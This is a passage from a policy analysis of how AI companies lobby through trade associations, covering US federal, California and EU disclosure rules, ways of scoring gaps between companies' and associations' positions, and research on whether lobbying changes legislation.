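Rights holders reply that the licensing deals prove a market exists, and that developers who train without paying are destroying it. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, the Writers Guild of America West and others made this argument against Ross, as did Thomson Reuters, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. The Copyright Office took a similar view of licences that are reasonably available.

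The deals also weaken the claim that licensing is unworkable, but only for large owners. If a developer set aside $1 billion for ten billion works, each work would earn an average of 10 cents, and sending the payment might cost more than that. A newspaper can negotiate one contract for millions of articles, but the owner of a small blog can't. Under a licence requirement, the New York Times could therefore be paid while most people whose writing is in the data get nothing.

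A deal that covers only the display of news in chatbot answers is poor evidence of a market for training licences. A deal to train on books that anyone can buy is much better evidence, because the developer could have just bought the books, so its payment is for permission to train. OpenAI's deals with other publishers could also hurt its defence more in New York, where The New York Times is suing it, than they would in California. Judges in New York must follow *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which an appeal court counted lost licence fees against an oil company that had photocopied scientific articles, partly because publishers had already set up a convenient way to pay.

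## What do lobbying disclosure laws reveal and miss?

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires quarterly reports on who lobbied, for which client, on what subject and at what cost. When an association hires lobbyists, the law treats the association, not its members, as the client. An association's letter to Congress also doesn't have to state who helped write it, unlike a brief in a federal appeal.

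An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and a lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, lists these thresholds, which still applied in 2026. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they contact covered officials more than once and, over three months, spend at least 20 percent of their time for the client on lobbying. A chief executive who phones five senators and spends the rest of the quarter running the company is therefore not a lobbyist, although a registered company must still report the cost of the calls.

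### Following one payment of dues

Suppose an AI company and 24 other companies each pay an association $400,000 in annual dues. The association spends 40 percent of that $10 million, or $4 million, on lobbying Congress. The company's share of that lobbying is $160,000. The company also spends $840,000 on its own federal lobbying.

| Record | Where the money appears | Does the public see who paid? |
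|---|---|---|
| Association's quarterly lobbying reports | $160,000, within a yearly total of $4 million | Only if the association has to name the company |
| Company's quarterly lobbying reports | $160,000, within a yearly total of $1 million | Yes, but not which association it paid |
| Association's Form 990, its annual tax filing | $400,000 within total dues, and $160,000 within total lobbying | No |
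| Company's tax return | $240,000 deducted as a business expense | No, because tax returns are confidential |

The company's total includes the $160,000 because a registered organisation must ask each of its associations what share of its dues pays for lobbying, and add that amount to its own lobbying expenses. Amazon's reported federal total should therefore include part of its dues, but outsiders can't tell how much because organisations don't have to report dues separately.

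Adding the two totals gives $5 million, although the company and the association spent only $4.84 million between them. If all 25 members file reports, the association's entire $4 million appears twice. If the association spends it on outside lobbying firms, the money appears a third time as those firms' income.

The same money can also go unreported at the federal level. The lobbying law's definition of lobbying excludes state lobbying and advertisements urging the public to contact legislators. If the association spends the $4 million fighting a California bill, and it and its members use that definition, their federal reports won't include any of it. But organisations may instead choose the tax code's definition, which covers both activities, and an association that does so must include its California spending in its federal report. Two associations with identical spending can therefore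 report very different totals.

Lawsuits don't count as lobbying under either definition, so NetChoice's court cases would not appear in these totals however much they cost.

Companies can't deduct lobbying as a business expense under the tax code. Associations must therefore tell members what share of their dues pays for lobbying or pay a "proxy tax", as the Congressional Research Service's *Deductibility of Corporate Campaign Expenditures* explains. For example, a company that loses a $160,000 deduction pays $33,600 more in tax at the 21 percent corporate rate. If the association doesn't notify its members, it pays 21 percent tax on its lobbying spending, and the company can deduct all its dues.

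In *American Society of Association Executives v. United States*, the Justice Department says the society chose to pay $56,900 in proxy tax rather than notify its members. The society then argued that the rule violated the First Amendment, and lost. An association reports its total dues and its choice between notice and tax in Schedule C of Form 990. It can get an extension to file the form until November of the following year, by which time many of the bills it lobbied on have passed or failed.

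### When must an association name a member?

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 required associations to name a member only if it gave more than $10,000 towards the lobbying in six months and controlled the lobbying "in whole or in major part". The National Association of Manufacturers later explained that associations like it could ignore this rule, because no member met the test as long as several took part in the lobbying.

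A 2007 law requires an association to name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling it. Congress has not raised the threshold since. Only the part of a member's dues that pays for lobbying counts towards the $5,000. At TechNet, where average dues can't be much more than $175,000 a year, an average member would pass the threshold if about 12 percent of its dues paid for federal lobbying.

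Taking an active part is harder to define. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give these examples:

| Company's role | What it pays | Must the association name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a board seat in a 20-member association that does a lot of lobbying | $20,000 a year for lobbying | Yes |
| Has a board seat in a 1,000-member association whose board only approves the lobbying budget | $20,000 a year for lobbying | No |
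| Helps plan strategy on the lobbying committee | $1,000 a month in dues | No, because it pays too little |
| Attends the annual meeting, informally sends in its priorities and answers lobbyists' questions | $30,000 a month for lobbying | No, because its role is passive |
| Helps direct the strategy of a ten-member coalition | $50,000 | Yes |

The company in the fourth row can stay anonymous even though it pays $360,000 a year and tells the association what it wants. An association could also help members stay anonymous by replacing its policy committee with a questionnaire to all members, because answering on the same terms as everyone else counts as passive participation.

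The largest exception lets an association leave an active member out of its filings if its public website lists the company as a member or contributor and the filing gives the web address. If six companies direct the lobbying of a 90-member association, it can publish all 90 names without showing which six. The exception doesn't cover a company that controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part", which under the guidance generally means 20 percent or more.

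### Why the court upheld the rule

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) kept the names of its more than 11,000 members confidential. Hundreds of them paid enough to pass the $5,000 threshold. In February 2008 NAM sued, arguing that companies would stop taking part in policy work if they feared the consequences of being identified. It also argued that Congress had been worried about "stealth coalitions", temporary groups with harmless-sounding names, not well-known associations.

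The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against NAM in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor*. Writing for the court, Garland (2009) accepted that disclosure can burden freedom of speech and association, but held that the rule passed even strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The public and Congress had a compelling interest in knowing who was paying to influence legislation. The law also applied to "any organization", not just to stealth coalitions. The word "manufacturers" revealed little about which of NAM's members wanted what, and the same is true of "technology" in the names of ITI and TechNet.

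NAM also pointed out that an association has to list its active members and the issues it lobbied on, but doesn't have to link them. If Google and Nvidia both helped direct an association's lobbying, a reader couldn't tell which of them worked on copyright and which on chip exports. Garland replied that a disclosure law can be constitutional without requiring everything it might have required. That answers the constitutional objection but doesn't close the gap in disclosure.

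### What no federal record shows

A quarterly report lists bill numbers, the provisions at issue, the lobbyists' names, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies. It doesn't have to identify which congressional offices they contacted or state whether the association supported the bill. ITI could therefore report lobbying the Senate on the Chip Security Act without disclosing that it opposed the bill. Its opposition is public because ITI published its arguments and journalists reported on its letter.

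The reports also don't show which member asked for a position, who drafted a letter, or what anyone said in a meeting. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public can't use that law to obtain a lobbyist's emails to a Senate aide. Outsiders usually depend on leaks, willing sources, or legislators who publish what they received. For example, the 2007 rule did not reveal the health insurers' 2009 payment to the US Chamber of Commerce.

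The disclosure rule that matters most for associations is also weakly enforced. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the annual audit by Congress's watchdog agency, examined a sample of 101 reports. Lobbyists could document the income or expenses in an estimated 94 percent of reports. Only four lobbyists said they had worked with an outside organisation that met the 2007 test, and one of the four had not disclosed it. GAO could not verify the other lobbyists' answers, because no independent source shows who takes part in an association's lobbying.

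The audit doesn't look for people who failed to register. Federal prosecutors in Washington can seek fines of up to $200,000 per violation and prison sentences of up to five years, but they reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions under the law in 2025. They mostly send reminders to people who have missed a filing.

### Counting AI lobbyists

The reports are more useful for measuring how many people lobby on a subject. For Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the reports for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022. About 90 percent of the matches for 2025 mentioned AI itself.

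Many of these lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. ITI and Google had 45 each.

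These numbers are a better measure of how many lobbyists worked on AI than of how much they worked on it. A lobbyist who raised AI once during a year of lobbying on taxes counts as much as one who worked only on AI. The search also missed lobbying that was described more vaguely, such as lobbying on data centres listed as "energy infrastructure".

The counts also can't show how much of an association's lobbying was for a particular member. The Data Center Coalition hired lobbyists who approached the White House in 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady learned from the coalition's website, not from the lobbying reports, that OpenAI and Anthropic were among its members.

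### Following lobbyists' phones

Some companies may lobby without appearing in the reports. *Corporate Shadow Lobbying* (2026), an unfinished draft by Eashwar Nagaraj, tried to count them using location data from 179 million smartphones. It identified phones that were regularly in the offices of lobbying firms, trade associations or companies' own lobbyists throughout the working day. It then looked at companies affected by three tax audit campaigns that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) launched in 2019. After a campaign began, lobbyists' phones appeared at these companies' headquarters and then at the IRS more often than did the phones of lobbyists linked to other companies under audit.

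About 40 percent of the companies that made such contacts, at the IRS or the Capitol, had filed no lobbying disclosure in 2019. The share was about 23 percent for companies that used outside lobbying firms and much higher for those that used trade associations. The draft's introduction gives the share for associations as 72 percent, but its results show that 18 percent had filed, which would make it 82 percent. About 29 percent of the companies made contact only through associations.

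A phone's location doesn't show what a lobbyist discussed, or for whom. An association's lobbyist might visit one member on Monday and go to the IRS about another member's problem on Wednesday. Even if the IRS visit was for the first member, the association may have reported the work in its own name, as the law requires. If that member had filed nothing itself, the study would still count it as not disclosing. Most IRS career staff also fall outside the law's list of covered officials, so many of these meetings would have been legal without any report. Nagaraj draws no conclusion about whether anyone broke the law.

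The 40 percent figure may be too low in one respect, because the study counted a company as disclosing if it filed any lobbying report that year, on any subject. But the figure concerns tax audits in 2019, and the largest AI developers already file reports. For them, the bigger problem is that the reports don't show what they asked their associations to do.

### How California and the European Union differ

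California requires a trade association that lobbies the state to name its members if it has 50 or fewer. ITI and TechNet both have more than 50. The state also requires a "lobbying coalition" to itemise what each member pays. This is a group of ten or more that forms mainly to influence policy and shares the cost of lobbyists. An established trade association that also offers its members other services is exempt from this requirement.

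California's definition of lobbying includes payments for urging the public to contact state officials, a kind of spending that federal reports can leave out. An advertising campaign against a bill like AB 1018 would count as lobbying in California if it urged people to contact state officials. The state's reports list the bills an association lobbied on and the agencies it lobbied, but not its meetings.

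The EU's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments meet. Registered associations list their member organisations, and registered companies list the associations they belong to. No law requires every lobbyist to register, but commissioners and senior officials generally may not meet unregistered lobbyists. Since 2025, Commission managers have had to publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists. Members of the Parliament must disclose their meetings, but don't have to publish minutes.

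| | US federal | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of an association | Active members paying over $5,000 a quarter, or a list on its website | All members, if there are 50 or fewer | Member organisations |
| Meetings | Only the chamber or agency | Only the bills and agencies | Commission meetings with minutes; Parliament meetings |
| Spending | Quarterly, to the nearest $10,000 | Quarterly | Yearly, in broad bands |

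EU disclosures therefore reveal more about access than American reports do, but are less precise about money. EU minutes can show what an association told an official, but not which member wanted it said. None of the three systems records how an association reached its position.

### Should associations have to reveal more?

The simplest reform would be to list dues separately in company reports. The company in the example would report $840,000 of its own lobbying and $160,000 through its association, so readers could avoid counting the dues twice. This would also give investors some of the information they have requested through shareholder proposals.

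Congress could also require lobbyists to disclose their positions on bills. Colorado already does, which is why lobbyists' positions on its 2024 AI law are public. In 2011, an American Bar Association task force recommended that more part-time lobbyists be required to register and that lobbyists name the congressional offices they contact. A much narrower bill, which the Senate passed without objection in 2025, would make lobbyists name any foreign government or party that helps direct their work, according to congress.wiki's *Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act* (2025). It would not require any new disclosure about trade associations' American members.

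A stronger reform would end the website exception and link each active member to the issues it worked on. The objection about freedom of association is most serious for this reform. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of a civil rights group whose known members had lost jobs and faced violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names, because the state collected far more than it needed.

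Google and Nvidia are in much less danger than those civil rights activists, but they have reason to fear retaliation from a government that buys their products and licenses their exports, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Companies might also speak less frankly in committee if their names appeared beside an unpopular position. They could leave more decisions to the association's staff, and the public would learn even less about what they wanted.

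A narrower rule could avoid some of this by applying only to members that pay more than, say, $50,000 a quarter towards lobbying and help direct the work on a particular bill. It could exempt any member that can show a real risk of reprisals. Start-ups and companies that only pay dues would keep their privacy. The rule would still miss a large member that got its way through an informal phone call, unless the law also changed what counts as taking an active part.

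## How can gaps between companies and their associations be measured?

Toenshoff could compare companies' climate positions with those of their associations because InfluenceMap had already scored both on the same scale. No one seems to have built an equivalent for AI, so claims about gaps between AI companies and their associations are usually based on a few well-known bills. Most of InfluenceMap's steps would also work for AI policy, but its climate benchmark would have to be replaced.

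### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

By November 2025, InfluenceMap covered more than 1,000 companies and 330 associations, according to its *Responsible Climate Lobbying* (2025). Its *LobbyMap Methodology* describes the five main steps of the process.

1. Divide climate policy into topics. InfluenceMap uses 13, such as carbon taxes, renewable energy and how openly a company reports its own lobbying.
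2. Collect public evidence, including websites, social media, comments to regulators, press reports, executives' statements and financial filings. InfluenceMap also requests documents under freedom of information laws.
3. Score each item from −2 for opposition to +2 for strong support. An organisation that supports a policy only on conditions that would weaken it gets −1.
4. Combine the items into a score from 0 to 100. Comments to regulators and executives' statements count most, newer items count more than older ones, and anything over five years old drops out. A score above 75 means broad support for policy that meets the Paris Agreement's goals, and a score below 50 means growing conflict with it.
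5. Score each association in the same way, then average the associations' scores for each company. An association counts for more if it is powerful or if the company's tie to it is strong, on a scale from 1 to 10. A board seat strengthens the tie, and so does a small membership, because each member then matters more.

The methodology explains these weights in words but gives no exact formula, so any worked example has to simplify.

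### A worked example for AI

Suppose an AI developer belongs to three associations, and legislators are considering four AI bills. Each organisation takes one position per bill, all four bills count equally, and an association's weight is the strength of its tie to the developer. Positive numbers mean support, and 0 means a mixed or unclear position.

| | Tie | Safety reports | Outside audits | Hiring software | Chatbot warnings | Score |
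|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | | +2 | Silent | Silent | +1 | 87.5 |
| Association A | 6 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 12.5 |
| Association B | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Association C | 2 | +1 | +1 | Silent | +1 | 75 |

To turn an average position into a score, add 2, divide by 4 and multiply by 100. The developer's average on the two bills it discussed is 1.5, so its score is 87.5. The score for its associations is

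(6 × 12.5 + 2 × 37.5 + 2 × 75) / 10 = 30

The gap is therefore 57.5 points. The developer said nothing about two of the four bills its associations lobbied on, so its rate of silence is 50 percent.

The developer keeps its score of 87.5 by staying silent on the audit and hiring bills and leaving the opposition to Association A. If it had opposed both bills in its own name, at −2 each, it would have scored about 44. The example leaves silence out of the score, as InfluenceMap does. InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* explains that this avoids penalising a company for ignoring policies that don't affect it. But it also rewards a company that lets its association do the unpopular lobbying, so the rate of silence should appear beside the score.

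Part of the gap also comes from comparing different bills. On the two bills the developer discussed, its associations score 40, which reduces the gap to 47.5 points.

### What happens when one weight changes

InfluenceMap lowers the strength of a company's tie to an association if the company has clearly said it disagrees with the association's position. Suppose the developer publishes such a statement about Association A, and a researcher cuts the tie from 6 to 2. The three associations then count equally, their combined score rises from 30 to about 42, and the gap shrinks by almost 12 points.

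A score for how responsible an AI developer is for a trade association's lobbying can reasonably treat the tie between them as weaker once the developer has expressed disagreement with the association. The same adjustment makes much less sense in a measure of disagreement, because it would shrink the measured gap even though the association hasn't changed its lobbying and the developer still pays its dues. A researcher measuring position gaps would do better to base the tie only on money, board seats and committee work.

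The strength of an AI company's tie to an association is hard to observe, because American disclosure law rarely reveals who sits on an association's committees. A researcher who knows that a developer has a committee seat might score the tie a 6, while one who sees only its name on a member list might score it a 2. Their results would then differ by 12 points even if they agreed about every bill. Publishing a range of results would be more honest.

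InfluenceMap can tolerate some mistakes because it may have several hundred pieces of evidence on one organisation, but a comparison based on four bills can't. For example, Anthropic's first letter on California's SB 1047, which asked for extensive changes, would probably earn −1 on InfluenceMap's scale, while its later, more favourable letter might earn +1. Choosing one letter over the other would change Anthropic's score on that bill by 50 points.

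### AI policy has no Paris Agreement

The main obstacle to copying InfluenceMap's method is its benchmark. In the Paris Agreement, governments committed to keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reviews the research on how to do that. InfluenceMap compares lobbying with the IPCC's findings, so it doesn't have to decide for itself which climate policies are good.

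Governments have not agreed on a comparable target for AI. Someone who expects frontier models to cause a catastrophe might give +2 for supporting outside audits, while someone who thinks audits would only delay useful products might give −2. In the example, a researcher who considered the audit bill harmful and the other three useful would reverse the signs in the audit bill's column. The associations' score would rise from 30 to about 44, and the gap would fall from 57.5 to about 43 points, even though no company or association had changed its position.

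InfluenceMap also uses government proposals as a benchmark, but only if lobbying hasn't already changed them significantly. That condition is hard to meet in AI policy. Workday, for example, said it had contributed to California's AB 2930, so a company that supported the original text might have been supporting wording that came from the industry.

Governments also disagree with one another. When a government rejects the Paris Agreement, InfluenceMap relies on the IPCC's findings instead. If the federal government wants to preempt state AI laws and California wants to pass them, researchers have no comparable authority to consult.

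### Scoring consistency instead

A researcher can measure the gap without choosing an ideal AI policy by checking only whether a company and its association agree on the same bill. In the example, the gap is 47.5 points across the two bills the developer discussed. Judging the audit bill harmful would not change this result, because the developer took no position on it.

Consistency with an association doesn't show that a company behaves well. A company that joined its association in fighting every safety law would have no gap. Google and Meta agreed with their associations on preemption, so they would appear more consistent than Anthropic, which contradicted TechNet on SB 53. This comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic was right about SB 53.

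Comparing a company's public positions with those of its associations can't score the bills on which the company stays silent, which is where an association offers the most deniability. A company with few open contradictions might agree with its associations or might just avoid the subject. A useful measure would therefore count agreements, contradictions and silences separately.

A fixed standard is still better for an investor or campaigner who already has a definite goal, such as mandatory audits, and wants to know who is helping to achieve it. Measuring the consistency between TechNet's positions and a particular member's own is better for finding out whether TechNet represents that member's views, since people who disagree about AI policy could still accept the result.

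### How existing AI trackers treat associations

The most prominent attempt to grade AI companies is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, one of which tracks how companies engage with AI safety laws, including through trade associations.

Seven experts graded the companies on whole subject areas, so lobbying has no separate grade. The experts could weigh the indicators as they wished. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators behind Anthropic's B+ and Meta's D+ for information sharing, and readers can't tell how much it affected either grade.

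The institute attributes associations' positions inconsistently. It lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google but not under OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, though all three also had ties to TechNet. It records "No public stance" on the bill for OpenAI and Meta. It treats Illinois's frontier AI bill, SB 315, more consistently, listing CCIA's opposition under both Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed that bill.

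The Future of Life Institute says that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act "through" Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA. For Google, which also supports CCIA, it says only that industry groups with ties to the company opposed the bill. *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), an earlier version of the institute's indicator, notes that Meta co-founded Tech:NYC. Co-founding the group is a stronger tie than ordinary membership, but it doesn't show that Meta asked any of the three groups to oppose the bill.

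The index also reflects the institute's policy views. Another indicator records whether companies endorsed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Readers who reject that goal have reason to be wary of the grades but can still use the evidence behind them.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, takes a simpler approach in his September 2025 list of company positions, which has no scores. For each main bill, it lists separately the companies and the trade groups that took a side. For the RAISE Act, it names CCIA, the AI Alliance and Tech:NYC, along with the large companies each represents. Readers can see the connection to Meta without being told that Meta opposed the bill. But the list predates the disputes over SB 315 and the Massachusetts evaluations, and someone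 would have to keep it up to date.

### Asking companies to compare positions themselves

Google, Meta and Amazon publish membership lists that show some of their ties to associations, but not where the companies and associations disagree. Investors concerned about climate change have asked companies to disclose more. In March 2022, a group including BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board launched a standard for responsible climate lobbying. It asks companies to check whether their own and their associations' lobbying fits the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and to report and address any conflicts. Companies often do this in an alignment review, which compares each association's positions with the company's own or with the climate goal.

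InfluenceMap (2024) grades the accuracy of what companies disclose and how well they deal with conflicts. This outside check matters because a company reviewing its own associations has an obvious reason to find few problems.

Other organisations give alignment little weight. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Policy engagement* describes an indicator for whether a company has a policy for when its association opposes climate rules. The indicator makes up only 1 percent of the performance assessment, so a company without such a policy would lose very little of its score.

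In a short alignment review, an AI developer could state, for each major bill, its own position, its associations' positions and whether it had objected before they took them. Legislators could then see when an association wasn't speaking for a particular member, which Meta's general disclaimer doesn't show. No leading developer is known to publish such a review.

Questionnaires are another option, but companies can decline to answer. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, asks them about their climate lobbying. If a company doesn't take part, InfluenceMap gives CDP's questionnaire no weight in that company's score, so refusing doesn't directly lower the score. The Future of Life Institute surveys AI companies, and five of the nine responded in 2026. It asks about whistleblowing, safety testing, internal use of models and safety practices. It could easily add a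 question about associations, though the companies with the largest gaps might be the least willing to answer it.

### What shareholders can force

Shareholders can propose that a company report on its lobbying, but at Alphabet and Meta such a proposal can't pass without the founders' support. Founders controlled 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

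In 2026, proposals to give every share one vote got 31.2 percent of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5 percent at Meta. If the founders opposed them and everyone voted, about two-thirds of the other votes at each company were in favour. A proposal on trade associations could be just as popular with outside investors and still fail.

None of the ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot was about lobbying. Average support for proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 7.6 percent in 2026. Investors who want lobbying disclosure would probably struggle to win support by presenting it as an AI issue.

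No founder has a majority of votes at Amazon or Microsoft, so outside shareholders could pass a proposal there, but they first have to get it onto the ballot. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, agreed with it on only five. Four of the twelve went to a vote. The SEC stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals Amazon tried to exclude that year reached shareholders. The earlier proposal on Amazon's indirect lobbying payments never reached a vote either.

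The SEC could in principle make every listed company disclose its trade association dues, but Congress has repeatedly used spending laws to stop it from writing such a rule.

Anthropic may soon face the same questions from investors. Its October 2026 stock market filing warns that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). To judge that risk, investors would have good reason to ask which associations still defend the company now that it has left ITI, and which ones lobby against laws it supports. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special share, so investors may not be able to insist on an answer.

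## How much do associations change policy?

TechNet and Anthropic wanted different things from California's SB 53, but a researcher can't tell whether either changed the law without knowing what legislators would have done without the lobbying. *Policy Influence*, a study of federal rulemaking, distinguishes between getting the result a group wanted (success) and causing that result (influence). An association that opposes a bill has success without influence if the bill would have failed anyway.

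An association can have a success rate as high as TechNet's 87 percent without influencing policy. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An association that opposed all of them and did nothing else would have got its way on 88 percent. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because TechNet's also covers subjects other than AI.

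It is just as easy to underestimate an association's influence, because groups lobby hardest where they expect a contest. In *Endogenous Cost Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Cameron (2006) found that interest groups spend more when their opponents control the legislature. Suppose an association ignores 80 bills that each have a 10 percent chance of passing and opposes 20 that each have a 60 percent chance, which its lobbying cuts to 40 percent. On average, eight bills in each group would pass. The bills it opposed would therefore pass at four times the rate of the others, even though its lobbying had stopped four of them.

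### What general research on lobbying has found

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington. About 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Existing policy had a large advantage, which helps associations when they fight a new AI law but hurts them when they ask Congress to preempt state laws.

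*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) compares lobbyists' positions on bills with the bills' outcomes in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which require lobbyists to disclose those positions. Lobbying predicted outcomes best when it was against a bill. It did not seem to win votes on the committees that handled the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. That link may not be causal, since lobbyists may be good at guessing which bills will stall.

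An experiment can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which legislators to lobby. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four such experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed 96 legislators about student aid and asked them to tweet their support. None of them did, nor did any of the 100 legislators who received no email. In another, a citizen advocate briefed legislators on bills for veterans, with no detectable effect. A legislative staffer who gave other legislators the same information raised support by about 4 percentage points.

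These results probably understate what associations can do. The lobbyists asked for public support for proposals already under consideration, whereas technology associations often want a bill changed or stopped. The experiments in the northern state also left out party leaders, in one case because the lobbyist needed to contact all of them. Leaders help decide which bills get a vote, and Butler and Miller's results suggest that lobbying matters most at this stage.

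### What interviews and comments reveal about AI policy

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence produces policy that serves private interests at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews about it in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Interviewees chose agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academia in 10.

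A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two European interviewees thought larger companies might have more control over what associations decide. Another interviewee called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. If so, claiming to speak for the whole industry helps an association influence policy even when some members disagree.

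Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about large companies using regulation to keep out competitors. But the interviews record what informed people believed before Colorado passed its first AI law, so they can't show how much any association changed a bill.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments sent to federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. After dropping comments under two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and some unusable files, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and it was reasonably accurate when they checked it against comments they had labelled by hand. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government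 documents and websites.

| Source cited | Citations by trade associations and coalitions, compared with businesses' comments of equal length |
|---|---|
| Legal sources | 3.3 times as many |
| Government documents | 2.3 times as many |
| Websites | 1.7 times as many |
| Research articles | No significant difference |

Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal case. Associations rarely cited their own research. Civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did.

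However, a count of citations can't measure how useful a comment is. A developer that cites nothing might tell an agency something new by describing how its model works. Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of the comments changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to one.

### Do comments change federal rules?

Research on subjects other than AI gives some idea of what to expect. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules but other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

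Later work supports part of this finding. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that the White House reviewed before agencies issued them. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the reviewers. The study found no such pattern for public interest groups, but The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) notes that those groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases, too few for a fair comparison.

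Studies that follow the text of rules more closely have found less influence. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments they reject partly to protect themselves in court.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke environmental rules into separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and matched them to 70,075 comments. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. But the agency may have rewritten controversial rules more thoroughly. Among obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically clear. Most of the revised obligations had attracted no comments.

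Even a change that a commenter requested may not be a concession. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* raises the possibility that agencies propose more than they want so that they can give some of it up. If an agency wants annual reports, proposes quarterly ones and then agrees to annual ones, an association can claim a victory even though the agency got what it wanted.

These studies concern agencies, which must consider the comments they receive. State legislators, who have no such duty, have decided most of the AI disputes in which associations took part. The AI case most like those studied is Colorado's rulemaking on automated decisions.

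### The record of wins and losses

Privacy law is probably the industry's clearest success in the states. After California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, industry lobbyists helped write an alternative, and more than a dozen states passed versions of it, according to Pluribus News. Some of those states might have passed a milder law than California's without the industry's help, but its terms might have been different.

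Associations generally failed to stop states from passing social media laws, then persuaded courts to block many of them. Counting bills also misses what happens before the final vote. California assemblymember Josh Lowenthal wanted to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harming children. The state Senate cut the maximum to $250,000 and made the law harder to trigger. Lowenthal then abandoned the bill as too weak, so the industry got the result it wanted without the bill being voted down.

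The associations have lost most of the fights over preemption in Congress. The Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but five months later President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The order gave the associations part of what the Senate had refused, though Trump had his own reasons for wanting it.

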